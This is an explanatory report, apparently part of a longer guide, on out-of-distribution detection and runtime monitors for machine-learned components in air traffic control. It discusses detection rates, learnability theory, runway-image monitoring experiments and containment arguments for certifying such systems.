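A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more OOD inputs. Published results often summarise this trade-off as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a more anomalous score than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.96 corresponds to about 80% detection at a 5% false alarm rate, but only 27% at 0.1%. An authority should therefore ask for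 the detection rate at the threshold the centre will use.

An air traffic control centre can easily measure the false alarm rate of an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, because it has plenty of normal traffic to test on. Its estimate of the detection rate is less reliable. If the detector caught 60 OOD inputs in a row, that would support a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, but only for the kinds of input among those 60.

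### What a detector can learn from normal data

Developers usually train a detector on normal data alone because they don't have examples of the unexpected inputs it will need to catch. In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues studied when this can work in principle. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) sets out the theory for two measures of success, average error and the area under the detection curve. It examines whether an algorithm, given enough normal data, can get arbitrarily close to the performance of the best possible detector. Its results imply that no single algorithm may be able to do this in every situation.

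Unusual inputs are difficult to detect when they overlap with normal ones. Suppose 2% of normal arrivals come in strong easterly winds. In one possible future, every faulty position report also comes from flights in easterly winds, and there are enough of them that the best detector would reject all such flights. In another, the faulty reports come from elsewhere, and the best detector would accept flights in easterly winds. The training data contain only normal flights, so they are the same in both futures. Any algorithm will therefore produce the same detector for both, and that detector will be wrong in at least one of them, however many normal flights the training data include.

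Detection is learnable in some narrower settings, for example when there are finitely many possible inputs and normal and unusual ones never overlap. A provider could meet the first condition by rounding the inputs to a fixed grid, but it can't guarantee the second, because a false aircraft position may be identical to a true one.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They note that detection works reasonably well in practice despite the pessimistic theory, and they distinguish two kinds of guarantee. Under a *uniform* guarantee, one fixed amount of data is enough for every problem of a given type, while under a *non-uniform* guarantee the amount needed can depend on the problem. In several cases where a uniform guarantee is impossible, they prove a non-uniform one and provide an algorithm.

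This is more encouraging for researchers than for an approval authority, because an applicant can't show that it has collected enough data if the amount needed depends on facts about future traffic that nobody knows. The theory still allows for useful detectors, but the case for one has to rest on assumptions about what could go wrong. The provider should write those assumptions down so that a reviewer can question them.

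### Detecting unusual inputs or wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should reject a model's wrong answers, whether or not the input is unusual, because a model can be right about an unusual input and wrong about an ordinary one. They think the field is mistaken in aiming to detect unusual inputs, and that researchers should evaluate monitors on how well they reject wrong answers. They call inputs that the model gets wrong *out of model scope*.

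One objection is that "out of distribution" (OOD) has no clear boundary. In one experiment, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2% and 37.9%, as a set of photographs was brightened in steps. The definition of OOD doesn't determine which step is the first to count. By contrast, anyone with labelled photographs can check whether the classifier's answer is wrong.

One experiment tested how well a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would catch a classifier's errors. It used two types of network and combined three sets of ordinary pictures with new kinds of object, changes such as blur, and deliberate attacks. The detector could be simulated because it was already known which pictures were OOD. It did best with new kinds of object, but even then it typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on ordinary pictures. It did worse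 with changed pictures and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

The best detector depended on whether the goal was to catch the network's errors or to find unusual pictures. A detector that draws boxes around the network's internal values for familiar pictures caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at finding unusual pictures. Leaving misclassified training pictures out when fitting a simple version of this detector raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

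Later work has partly adopted this view. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose alarm thresholds, defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones. Dario and colleagues, whose team includes Guérin and Delmas, however, use separate monitors for ODD violations, OOD inputs and signs of error inside the model, arguing that each catches problems the others miss.

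In air traffic management, monitors are clearly better aimed at detecting wrong answers than out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs when the correct answer soon becomes known. For example, a centre can compare thousands of predicted landing times with the real ones and check whether the monitor flagged the bad predictions. This is harder for a conflict-resolution adviser, whose errors are rarely so clear. A monitor trained to recognise past errors may also miss errors with a new cause, so an OOD check remains useful as a precaution.

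### Two experiments with runway images

Dario and colleagues tested their three monitors on a small network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The operational design domain (ODD) monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude. The out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compared each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges with those of the training images. The third monitor looked for unusual values inside the network.

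The table gives the results as percentages of all test images, except for the last column, which follows from the other figures.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Model error | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
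| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 41% of all images. The errors they caught made up 9.7% of all images, compared with the 8.2% expected from rejecting the same number at random. The accepted answers therefore improved little, as the last column shows. The model error monitor did best relative to the number of images it rejected, catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have. The ODD monitor, however, is meant to reject images from outside the landing area whether or not the network gets them right.

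A second test used damaged images, with three strengths each of brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur. Here the OOD monitor did much better. With the mildest noise, the network made errors on 31.9% of images and the monitor caught all of them, but only by rejecting nearly every image, including the 68% the network had handled correctly. With a medium level of frosted blur, though, the network made errors on 38.6% of images and the monitor caught only 6.0 percentage points of these. The model error monitor caught few errors on noisy images, perhaps because the noise also disturbed the internal values it relied on.

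These results probably make the method look somewhat worse than it is, because the researchers used simple monitors, judged each image separately and counted a runway as found only if the network located it quite precisely. They still concluded that the monitors reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems. Finding a runway is easier with a camera at an airport than with one on an aircraft, because the airport camera views the same scene every day. It would also record fog and glare regularly, so developers could train the network on both.

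Valentin and colleagues trained a model to find the four corners of a runway in images from two simulators and two satellite sources. They then broke the model's internal values down into 512 recurring patterns. They classed patterns that behaved the same way across all four sources as *content*, such as runway edges, and the rest as *style*, such as haze or colour. The model's predictions depended almost entirely on the content patterns.

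One detector checks whether the model has found enough of the features it needs. It used only 34 patterns, 78% of them content patterns, and reached an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial dataset. An image could be inside the operational design domain (ODD) and look ordinary but still fail this check. The method gives a reviewer something concrete to inspect, which the other detectors mostly don't. However, the artificial test doesn't show how the detector would respond to an unplanned problem in service.

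Developers could similarly check whether a speech recogniser depends on the words or on the hiss of a particular radio. They would need recordings of the same kinds of instruction from several centres to separate the two. A climb predictor has only a few inputs, so its engineers could learn much about what it depends on by changing them one at a time.

### Whether these limits rule out critical uses

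Opinions differ on how far these problems will block the use of learned components in critical functions. Dario and colleagues consider current monitors inadequate. EASA's draft specifications exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic, at least for now. The FAA was more optimistic in 2024. It wrote that, with focused research, EASA, the FAA and other authorities might agree on methods for highly critical frozen models in three to five years. People who favour containment think a provider does not need to understand the model's behaviour on strange inputs if the ODD is narrow and the fallback is safe.

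The containment argument works fairly well in theory. Suppose one flight in 1,000 is out of distribution, the detector misses 5% of these, and the model is wrong about half of those it misses. One flight in 40,000 then gets a wrong answer with no warning, which is about one every eight days at a centre with 5,000 flights a day. Suppose a narrower operational design domain excludes thunderstorms, rare aircraft types and areas with known navigation interference, so that only one accepted flight in 100,000 is out of distribution. If the other rates stay the same, undetected errors fall to about one every two years.

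Either rate might be acceptable for an arrival predictor, because a controller still separates the traffic. For a system that separated aircraft by itself, even the second would be far too high unless another defence caught the errors. The calculation also depends on how common the remaining OOD flights are and how often the detector catches them, and nobody can measure either properly. Past data can't show how common these flights will be, because they are the ones the designers did not think to exclude. The 95% detection rate comes from other kinds of unusual input, so it may not apply to them. A narrow ODD reduces exposure to known problems but protects much less against unknown ones.

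The independence of the remaining defences therefore matters more than the out-of-distribution detector's score. Ground radar can expose a false satellite position because it measures the aircraft's position separately, but a conflict alert that uses the same false position can't. For a critical function, the provider would have to show that the system stays safe when the model is wrong and the detector raises no alarm. If it can, the detector mainly improves efficiency. Otherwise, the safety argument depends on a detection rate for events that have never happened, and an authority would be right to reject it.

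Correctly detecting unusual inputs can also cause problems, because they come in groups. A detector that normally rejects a few flights an hour may reject every flight in a region when interference begins. All of those flights need the fallback at once, while pilots are reporting navigation problems and asking for headings. The safe traffic limit therefore depends on what controllers can manage when the tool rejects every flight.
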